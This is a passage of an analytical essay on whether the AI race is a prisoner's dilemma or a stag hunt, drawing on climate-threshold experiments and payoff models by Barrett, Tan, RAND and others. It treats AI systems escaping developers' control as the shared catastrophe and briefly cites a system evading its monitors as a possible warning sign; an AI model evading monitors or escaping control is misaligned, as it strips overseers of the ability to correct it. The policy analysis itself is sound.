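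Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a system, whether they can inspect its workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Good practices spread to competitors, and carefully built systems can help defend against carelessly built ones. On this account, each careful developer makes the world safer, so partial cooperation is worth having. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, and would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. This suggests that he sees at least one line that no developer should cross, and so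 that cooperation is sometimes needed, not just preferable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, objects that the central claim is asserted rather than argued. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, developers that copy one another's best practices are converging on standards that are still too low, and having five careful developers instead of three does not help. Evidence from current models can't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether methods that work on systems people can supervise will keep working on systems they can't.

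A third group fears a rival's victory more than a shared catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a country months behind might never catch up, and that any arms control would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them and still answer an attack, but a state that has refrained from building superintelligence cannot respond when a rival switches one on. Similar fears shape American policy. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

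For this group, the danger is partial cooperation. If both sides race, their own side may win, but if only their side stops, it will certainly lose, perhaps for good. People can hold both this fear and Amodei's view, as he does. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is competitive near the frontier, and it urges policies to secure the first. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, concluded that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both want to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but an offer of joint restraint will provide little assurance if the other side sees it as a way to preserve a lead.

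Whether losing the race should be feared more than a shared catastrophe depends partly on whether the winner could control its system. Losing to a rival is a separate disaster only if the rival has that control. Anyone who thinks that unlikely should worry little about who finishes first. If control is taken for granted, there is no shared catastrophe to weigh against the fear of losing. Most people in the debate fall between these positions, and for them the type of game changes when the probability of catastrophe passes some threshold.

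### When the threshold is known

Climate researchers have studied a closely related problem for longer, with both theory and experiments. Greenhouse gases do gradual damage, and beyond some concentration they may also trigger an abrupt catastrophe. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds such a threshold to the usual model of climate treaties. If a country cuts its emissions by a, and all N countries together cut theirs by A, the country's payoff is

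bA − sa²/2, with a further loss of C if A falls short of the threshold A*.

Here b is the benefit to each country of one unit of emissions reduction, and s sets how fast the cost of further cuts rises. Without the catastrophe, each country would cut emissions by b/s, where one more unit costs it as much as it gains. Every country would be better off if they all cut N times as much, but none has a reason to, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

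Now suppose the catastrophe is real and each country must cut A*/N to prevent it. If the others do their share, a country that cuts only b/s sets off the catastrophe and suffers it too. It does better to make its full cut as long as C is at least (s/2)(A*/N − b/s)². For example, with b and s both equal to 1 and a share of 5 units, a country gains 8 units on balance by cutting only b/s, so a loss above 8 from the catastrophe is enough to deter it. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. The bad equilibrium remains, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone, but a treaty only has to set each country's share and give countries reason to expect that the others will do theirs. If C is too small, the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

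The incentive to do less than one's share also returns, for most values of C, if nobody knows where the threshold is. A country that does slightly less then makes disaster slightly more likely rather than certain. It saves the full cost of the effort it avoids but bears only its own part of the added risk. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't bring the incentive back, because countries still know where the threshold is, even if they don't know how bad crossing it would be.

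### What happened in the laboratory

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues ran the first well-known experiment on this kind of problem in 2008. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

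The payoffs explain much of this result, so it does not prove that people neglect small risks. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group met the target. If nobody paid anything, players would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups in the 10 per cent condition were better off missing the target, so missing it was not a failure to cooperate. A 10 per cent risk of human extinction is different because people could lose more than twice what they would give up for safety.

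The five failures at 90 per cent are harder to excuse. Barrett attributes them mainly to the ban on communication and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one of the six stayed out, the other five could contribute only €84 in total and leave the outsider to supply the remaining €36. The outsider would end up with €4, compared with €20 if it joined, so all six would join.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory with communication allowed. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into forty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but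 neither was binding.

In one condition the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone bought 15, each student finished with €32.50, counting a fixed sum that all of them received. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 would get €22.75. In another condition the spin of a wheel set the threshold after the purchases, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. To be safe the group had to buy all 200, which would leave each student with €30. But a student who skipped the costly chips while everyone else bought them could expect €38. Within the uncertain range, each chip reduced the risk by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to every member. Together with the usual 5 cents, a costly chip returned 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group.

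When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the catastrophe. The other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. Average purchases fell from about 150 chips per group to fewer than 80 under uncertainty, although students who did not know the threshold had proposed higher targets than those who did.

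Students also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, 82 per cent bought fewer, or 75 per cent if the size of the loss was uncertain as well. Two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold still failed, each because one of its ten members bought far fewer chips than pledged.

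### How much uncertainty is too much?

A follow-up experiment varied the width of the uncertain range. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, theory predicts that groups will succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large. The payoffs of the earlier experiment show roughly where the dividing line falls. If the range is w chips wide, a costly chip reduces the buyer's own expected loss by €15/w and returns the usual 5 cents, which together cover its €1 price only if w is below about 16. Behaviour fitted the prediction closely. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was between 145 and 155.

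By the same arithmetic, an uncertain threshold does not always bring back the prisoner's dilemma. With a range of 100 chips, a player would buy costly chips out of self-interest alone if the catastrophe cost each player more than €95 instead of €15. Barrett discusses the limiting case, the economist Martin Weitzman's argument in which the expected loss from climate change is infinite. Every country would then do all it could, whether or not others did. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same case about AI. Barrett does not accept that people value their survival without limit, and neither the history of nuclear weapons nor ordinary behaviour suggests that they do. Still, a large enough loss can remove the prisoner's dilemma, as a precise threshold does in the laboratory, provided the players believe they face such a loss.

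The most recent replication, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), gave groups more time and gave some of them a warning. Its 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, with $40 each, and made pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range were told, without advance notice, that it had narrowed.

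| Experiment | What players knew of the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, one round | Exact value | 85% |
| | Between 100 and 200 | About 0% |
| | Between 145 and 155 | 75% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, ten rounds | Exact value | 90% |
| | Between 0 and 240 | 42% |
| | Narrowed to 84–156 | 38% |
| | Narrowed to 108–132 | 61% |

Uncertainty did harm again, though less than in the one-round game. The 42 per cent is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the range was so wide that even a perfectly united group would have done best to contribute about $107 and accept a 56 per cent chance of disaster. The groups gave $101 on average, so they were cooperating quite well, and guaranteeing safety cost more than it was worth. Better evidence of temptation comes from the groups whose range narrowed to $84–156. Their best joint choice was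 to pay $156 and be safe, but they paid $109.

The narrower warning seems to have helped, but the increase from 42 to 61 per cent could be chance because each condition had only ten groups. Only two of the ten groups given that warning paid enough to guarantee safety, which required $2 more from each player than a fair share of the expected threshold.

*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 256 Colombian fishers. Unlike the players in these university laboratories, the fishers went on cooperating on average when they faced a threshold. They depend on a shared resource in daily life and may have brought habits to the game that students lack. Hurlstone and colleagues also note earlier evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, so warning people about a threshold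 may still help even when nobody knows where it is.

### From chips to capabilities

Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape control, and developers approach that level in steps. Each step brings its developer a sure gain and everyone a small additional risk, as when a student in the laboratory game decides not to contribute a costly chip. This part of the theory carries over most directly to AI. A company may take one step more than the group would want even if it is careful and believes that a threshold exists. There is also reason to discount voluntary promises to slow down, because pledges in the laboratory were reliable only when players knew the threshold exactly or to within about 10 per cent.

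Warnings are less promising for AI than for the climate. Developers can learn from an incident, such as a system evading its monitors, that the danger is nearer than they thought, but not where the threshold lies to within 10 per cent. Capability has no agreed unit for measuring the distance to the threshold. Developers could agree on a line, such as a limit on how far AI may automate AI research. That would give them a common target, but crossing it would not in itself cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe would not deter them. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their limit because a limit chosen by politicians would have the same weakness.

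In other respects, coordination is harder for AI developers than it was for the students in the experiments. The students' chips were interchangeable, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. Barrett's imagined treaty also relies on someone making up the shortfall, in this case an outsider who would rather do so than lose everything. But four developers that stop completely cannot make up for a fifth that builds an uncontrollable system. The students could also save money at one another's expense, but none of them could win power over the rest, which is the prize that Aschenbrenner and Ash have in mind.

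The most fundamental difference is that the students agreed about the game. They all read the same instructions, watched the same wheel and knew the odds. AI developers and governments disagree about whether there is a threshold, where it lies and what would happen beyond it. Experiments have explored this kind of uncertainty only a little. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups did worse in some studies when they did not know the probabilities, but no differently in others. None of these studies includes players who are convinced that the catastrophe is a myth. Good evidence that the others will hold back would not persuade such a player to do the same, because the player doubts the danger itself.

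A player who does not fear the catastrophe might still cooperate to avoid other losses. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-member countries. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, once the lost trade costs more than free riding saves, every country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. The treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game without anyone having to know how much damage the ozone layer could bear. A similar penalty could work on a government that dismisses the risks of AI, if the members of an agreement control something it needs and are willing to withhold it.

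## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: what the probability of catastrophe changes

A race between two developers to build superintelligence changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe passes a threshold, which a short calculation gives. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* presents a version in which each developer either builds or holds back, and the first superintelligence determines the outcome for both. With probability q, the winner loses control of its system and both sides suffer a loss of size C. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative because the winner takes something from the loser. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0.

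### Where the game changes

These assumptions fix the four payoffs:

- R = 0, if both hold back.
- T = (1 − q)W − qC, for building alone.
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qC, for each if both build.
- S = (1 − q)L − qC, for holding back alone.

A developer that is sure of the other's restraint compares R with T. Holding back is better if qC is larger than (1 − q)W, which is the same as

q > W/(W + C).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, C is 9W and the threshold is W/(10W), or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Hunter Ash, who argued that a state without superintelligence cannot retaliate, also wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By this calculation, that is true only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good.

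The table gives one developer's payoffs for W = 10, L = −10 and C = 90, which puts the threshold at 10 per cent.

| Outcome | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both build (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holds back alone (S) | −14 | −26 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, building alone is the best of the four outcomes and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but at 20 per cent building alone is worse than joint restraint, which makes the game a stag hunt. Grace made the underlying point in TIME in 2023, arguing that rushing can be a losing move because the AI itself may win the race.

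The threshold doesn't depend on L or the odds of winning. A developer whose rival has stopped cannot lose the race, so the fear of losing doesn't affect that choice.

### Why a racer's rival keeps racing

If the other developer is building, the relevant comparison is between P and S. Both contain the term −qC, which drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2.

This is positive whenever q is below 1 and winning is better than losing, so racing is the best response to a rival who races, however terrible the catastrophe. In the example with q at 20 per cent, racing is better by 8 units (−18 against −26). With C ten times as large, the payoffs are −180 and −188, and racing is still better by 8. In the model, only the first system can cause a catastrophe, and the probability is the same whether one developer builds or two. Joining the race therefore changes only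 who benefits if there is no catastrophe.

A reader of Grace's essay on the Trojan horse race objected that a rational player has only two strategies, to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game. That is a fair description of the two equilibria of a stag hunt, and the second of them requires assurance. If L = −W and a developer thinks that the other will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

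p > (1 − q)W/(qC).

With C = 9W, p must exceed 90 per cent when q is 11 per cent, 44 per cent when q is 20 per cent, and 11 per cent when q is 50 per cent. So when q is just past the threshold, an agreement is possible but a small doubt will break it.

Fear of losing does raise the required p. At a 20 per cent risk, it rises from 44 to 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. People who dread a rival's victory therefore need more evidence of the rival's restraint than others would, but their dread does not by itself make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

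### Deadlock and harmony

The essay assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. But a safe superintelligence might create new wealth, or the winner might treat the loser mildly. Either would make W larger than the loser's loss, and two developers with equal chances would then expect to gain from a race if the risk were small enough. With W = 10, L = −4 and C = 90, P is positive when q is below 3.2 per cent. The game is deadlock in that range, since both sides prefer racing to joint restraint. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 3.2 and 10 per cent and a stag hunt above that.

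Harmony, in which holding back is best whatever the other developer does, appears in this model only when catastrophe is certain. It becomes much more likely if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, as the essay's author acknowledges in a reply to a reader. If the loser's system has a probability r of causing one after the winner's has proved safe, a second racer adds to the total risk, so the expected loss from catastrophe is no longer the same whether that developer races or holds back. With L = −W, holding back is the better response to a racer when r is above W/C, which is 11 per cent if C = 9W.

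How much this changes depends on how well the winner can contain the loser's failures. If both systems are equally likely to fail, and a safe winner can contain half of the loser's failures, r is q/2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma below 10 per cent, a stag hunt between 10 and 22 per cent, and harmony above 22 per cent. If the winner can contain all of them, r is zero and the stag hunt never becomes harmony. The disagreement over whether only the first system matters therefore affects both the size of the risk and whether a frightened developer has a selfish reason to stop while its rival goes on.

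### Slower development instead of none

In these calculations, holding back means not building at all. Most company heads want pacing, in which somebody still builds the system but more carefully. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this kind of choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They assume that one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to finish gets a payoff of A, and the second gets a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

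Two countries at the baseline pace are equally likely to finish first. A country that accelerates alone cuts the other's chance of finishing first to x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16 units. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and a stag hunt if it is above. The report therefore describes two possible games, despite its title. The temptation to accelerate is smaller than the temptation to build in a choice between building and not building, because a country that keeps to the agreement may still win and gets something even if it loses. If each country would lose 900 units in a catastrophe, an added risk of 2 percentage points makes c 18, which is enough to remove the temptation.

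Once the rival has accelerated, both countries suffer c whether or not the other country accelerates too, so accelerating is again the best reply. This follows from the model's odd assumption that both countries suffer all of c even if the careful one finishes first. If they suffered it only when a country that had accelerated won, the same numbers would give a prisoner's dilemma for c below 23, a stag hunt between 23 and 53, and harmony above 53. Under that assumption, a careful country would make the world safer by staying in the race, since it might win.

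*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that possibility in its model. A state that races has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses is slower but would cause none if it won. If two states are equally matched and only one pauses, it still has about an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, so pausing lowers the risk to everyone from 15 to about 12 per cent. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

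For equal states, their formulas give two thresholds. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when C is above about 1.6, and to a rival that races when C is above about 8.9. The game is a stag hunt between the two thresholds, and both states race below the lower one. If the result depends more on luck, so that cutting safety work gives less of an advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if the loser keeps part of the prize.

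Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. The mathematics is sound, but the "moratorium" in their model is more favorable to the states that join it than a real halt would be. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and a state that pauses alone may still build it before a rival that races. This is closer to perfectly safe pacing than to a halt. A state that stopped completely would have no chance of winning and could not lower the risk from a rival that continued. Their lower threshold, at which a pause holds between states that trust each other, has a counterpart in the other models. Their upper threshold, above which trust is unnecessary, depends on the paused state's chance of winning.

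### States that only want to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, without calculating any threshold. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it is finished. An advantage large enough to defeat a great power requires a very rapid leap in capability, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country's institutions.

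Their result follows from the formula above if W is close to zero. A state that wants security and does not want to dominate gains little from building while its rival holds back, so almost any danger makes it prefer joint restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the other state is more than 11 per cent likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could survive imperfect verification. The inference is valid, but the 11 per cent depends on the illustrative payoffs, and a state with imperial ambitions would have a larger W.

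Even a defensive state can have a reason to build a superintelligence. In one example, the United States believes it would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese domination and a loss of control as equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for abstaining, so the United States builds. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

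A different view of defeat might do the same. If China were also 90 per cent likely to keep control, abstaining would carry a 2 per cent risk of the common catastrophe and an 18 per cent risk of domination. The United States should then abstain if it thinks domination is less than 44 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on a similar choice during the development of the atomic bomb, when scientists briefly feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Strategists who treat the loss of sovereignty as the worst thing that can happen to a state make the opposite judgement, often without defending it.

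### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a race if everyone shares it. He compares a leader, which deploys first, with a follower, which waits. In a winner-takes-all race, in the notation used here, the leader's expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qC − I, where I is the cost of deploying, and the follower's is −qC. Because −qC is in both payoffs, it cancels, and leading is better whenever (1 − q)W is greater than I, regardless of the size of C.

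With q at 10 per cent, I at 9 and C at 900, a developer would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 110. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", because developers in it deploy even though they expect to lose. A greater danger makes the region larger. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, for example, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper one rises to 210.

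This is the same subtraction that made racing the best reply to a racer. Tan's developer compares leading with following, and somebody deploys in both cases. Tan explains that he differs from Abraham and colleagues because their countries choose before the race begins, while he studies a race in progress, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating.

Suppose we restore the missing outcome, in which neither developer deploys and both get 0. Inside the suicide region, deploying alone yields less than 0, so a developer that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. If it expected its rival to deploy, it would try to deploy first. These are the best replies of a stag hunt, so the suicide region is the range in which the game is a stag hunt. As C rises, so does the size of this range, where two developers that distrust each other will destroy themselves but two that trusted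 each other would stop.

Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence, in which a worse disaster does make a first strike less attractive. But in his nuclear case, a state that waits survives because its rival also waits, whereas in his AI case the rival deploys. The two situations do differ, since fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear rival, and a state without superintelligence may have nothing to retaliate with. Something else, such as inspections, would have to restrain an AI developer. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which puts the argument in plain language, says that states will race because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat", but defeat is guaranteed only if the rival is certain to deploy and certain to keep control of its AI.

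Tan also points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This fits his model, but two other explanations fit equally well. The two governments may have been in a stag hunt in which each expected the other not to pause, or they may not have believed the warnings.

The cancellation also depends on both developers being equally careful. If one believes that its own system would fail with probability 10 per cent and its rival's with probability 20 per cent, leading has an additional benefit of 0.1 × C, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the developers most afraid of AI may race hardest. Two rivals can each believe that the other is less careful. The premium disappears if the rival stops building, because there is then no dangerous system to pre-empt.

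| Model | What holding back means | Does it lower the risk from a racing rival? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Not building | No | Prisoner's dilemma when q is below W/(W + C), stag hunt above |
| Abraham and colleagues | Building at a safer pace | No | Prisoner's dilemma if the advantage from speed exceeds the shared cost, otherwise stag hunt |
| Katzke and Futerman | Not building | No | Stag hunt |
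| Roussel and colleagues | Building safely, with some chance of winning | Yes | For equal states: race, stag hunt or harmony, as the loss grows |
| Tan | Waiting while the rival deploys | No | Race, whatever the size of the loss |

### Whose probability counts

Each developer acts on its own estimate of q, which may differ from the other's. With W = 10, L = −10 and C = 90 as before, suppose one developer puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The less worried developer will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would prefer to hold back, but its best reply to a racer is to race, so both race. A treaty without penalties can hold only if the less worried developer's estimate is also above its threshold. Abraham and colleagues likewise make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the danger.

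*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that most people with the authority to decide already take the risk seriously enough. Besides the figures of 10 per cent or more from Amodei and Musk, it cites Sam Altman's remark that the probability is "not zero", a similar remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control over AI. This evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. "Not zero" could mean one in a thousand, and at that probability the race would be a stag hunt only if a catastrophe were at least 999 times as bad as victory is good. Company heads also do not decide for governments, and Xi's mention of the risk does not show what his government would give up to avoid it.

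Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Their companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, concedes that the major powers still seem to expect racing to bring them more benefit than harm. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so investment is a better guide to what states believe. By that measure, they have not crossed the threshold.

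### What people stand to gain

The calculation also depends on how decision-makers weigh victory against catastrophe. A reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age within a few decades might see superintelligence as the only chance of a very long life. For such a leader, W could equal C, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent, or be twice C, which puts it at 67 per cent. The author replied that most politicians do not think about life extension when they make these decisions, although heads of AI companies might. That is plausible, and it suggests a company and its government could be playing different games in the same race.

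Setting the payoff of joint restraint at 0 also leaves out the benefits of AI that both sides forgo. If AI would cure diseases and raise incomes, each side loses those gains for as long as the restraint lasts. If that loss is k for each side, the threshold rises to (W + k)/(W + C). With W = 10, C = 90 and k = 5, it is 15 per cent instead of 10. For a short pause, k is small and hardly changes the threshold, but it could be large for a permanent ban. A leader who gives weight to the deaths of foreigners and future generations has a larger C and therefore a lower threshold.

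Nobody can measure W or C, and the answer depends heavily on their ratio. The formula is most useful for exposing inconsistent positions. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and calls extinction incomparably worse than losing a market cannot consistently claim that self-interest compels developers to build when everyone else has stopped.

### The case for racing to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is serious and wants the United States to race anyway. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons and sensors 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could produce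 a similar gap in a few years, and that the leader might even be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles. He expects China to compete by stealing American algorithms and building power plants faster than the United States.

He also argues that racing now would give developers time to be careful later. They may need to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, or to move much of their computing power to safety research. A country could do this without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He thinks treaties are too easy to break, so a large democratic lead is probably the only hope.

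In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner makes W and the loss from losing very large, puts p near zero, and assumes that a comfortable lead would reduce q. If he is right about p, the rest of the game hardly matters, because racing is the best reply to a racer. But the public lead at the end of 2026 is three or four months, much closer to his bad case than to his good one. A rival that sees the United States sprinting for a decisive advantage also has strong reason to sprint.

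*Against racing to AGI* disputes this argument's estimates of both the benefits and the dangers of racing. A decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, and rivals have ways to prevent that. They can steal a model, or sabotage or bomb a data centre. The paper rates AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems. Rapid self-improvement might produce the necessary lead, but it would also make a loss of control more likely.

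An argument for racing has to assume both a high W and a low q. With C at 90, increasing W from 10 to 30 raises the threshold from 10 to 25 per cent, which seems to favour racing. But if the explosive progress that makes victory so valuable also raises q from 10 to 30 per cent, the game is still a stag hunt.

The paper makes its argument through a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The added risks lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about a decisive victory lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation and possibly deterrence raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

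The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the final step assumes that cooperation can work, which Aschenbrenner denies. But the paper also understates its case by subtracting the risk of catastrophe only when both sides race, although a lone racer could lose control as well. Counting that risk would make racing alone worse than joint restraint, which would make the game a stag hunt without the disputed step.

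### Is the rival certain to race?

*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that a race to artificial general intelligence had not begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models had open weights. It rejected the premise that a rival is certain to race whatever happens, and took no position on what a state should do if that were true. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* went further and described the race as mostly an American idea. According to this reader, Chinese planning documents call for spreading cheap models through industry, not for reaching superintelligence first.

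If that is right, American developers face a rival that is mostly holding back, and the comparison that applies to them is between R and T. Rushing would be a mistake for any of them whose estimate of q is above the threshold, and could bring about the race they fear. However, China's plans could change, and models that spread cheaply through industry still improve. The evidence supports a p well above zero, but not the 90 per cent that a developer only just past the threshold needs.

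All but one of these calculations also treat the choice as final, although developers revise their plans every few months. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose again each round until one develops artificial general intelligence. Restraint is then easier to sustain if careful development brings high returns in the meantime and the breakthrough seems far away. As the breakthrough approaches, the interim returns matter less, and the countries' decisions depend more on the final prize and the shared cost, as in the one-off game.

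## Many developers, unequal in position and in caution

A pause that requires every developer to take part becomes harder to rely on as the number of developers grows. If each of n developers is 95 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the probability that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. That is 90 per cent for two developers, 74 per cent for six and 36 per cent for twenty.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to trust the others. In the stag-hunt version of the weapons example, a country does better to refrain only if its neighbour is more than 90 per cent likely to refrain. If it has five neighbours and any one of them could ruin it, each must be 98 per cent likely to refrain. With nineteen neighbours, each must be 99.4 per cent likely to do so. Intelligence about a foreign government or a rival company rarely justifies that much confidence.

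It is too pessimistic to assume that developers decide independently, since they watch one another and react to the same events. If all six always made the same choice, the chance that they would all show restraint would be 95 per cent, the same as for one developer. Being able to tolerate one holdout helps about as much. The group's chance of staying safe is then 97 per cent with six developers and 74 per cent with twenty.

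### The lowest effort in the group

Economists have studied this difficulty with the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt for many players. The classic experiment is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each picked a number from 1 to 7 and could not talk to each other. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student got $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1.

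Nobody in this game can gain by cheating. A student who picks one number lower than the others saves 10 cents but loses 20, and one who picks a number higher wastes 10. Any number that all of them pick is therefore an equilibrium, and 7 is the best for everyone. Yet the lowest pick in the large groups soon fell to 1, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were picking 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of picking higher numbers for a few rounds, most students moved up to 7, but the groups fell again once the cost returned. Most pairs who stayed together reached 7 and kept to it.

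The payoffs show why group size matters so much. Suppose a student expects that either all the others will pick 7 or at least one will pick 1. Picking 7 pays $1.30 in the first case and 10 cents in the second, while picking 1 pays 70 cents either way, so 7 is better only if the chance that all the others pick it is above one half. A student with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of that partner, but a student with fifteen others needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of them.

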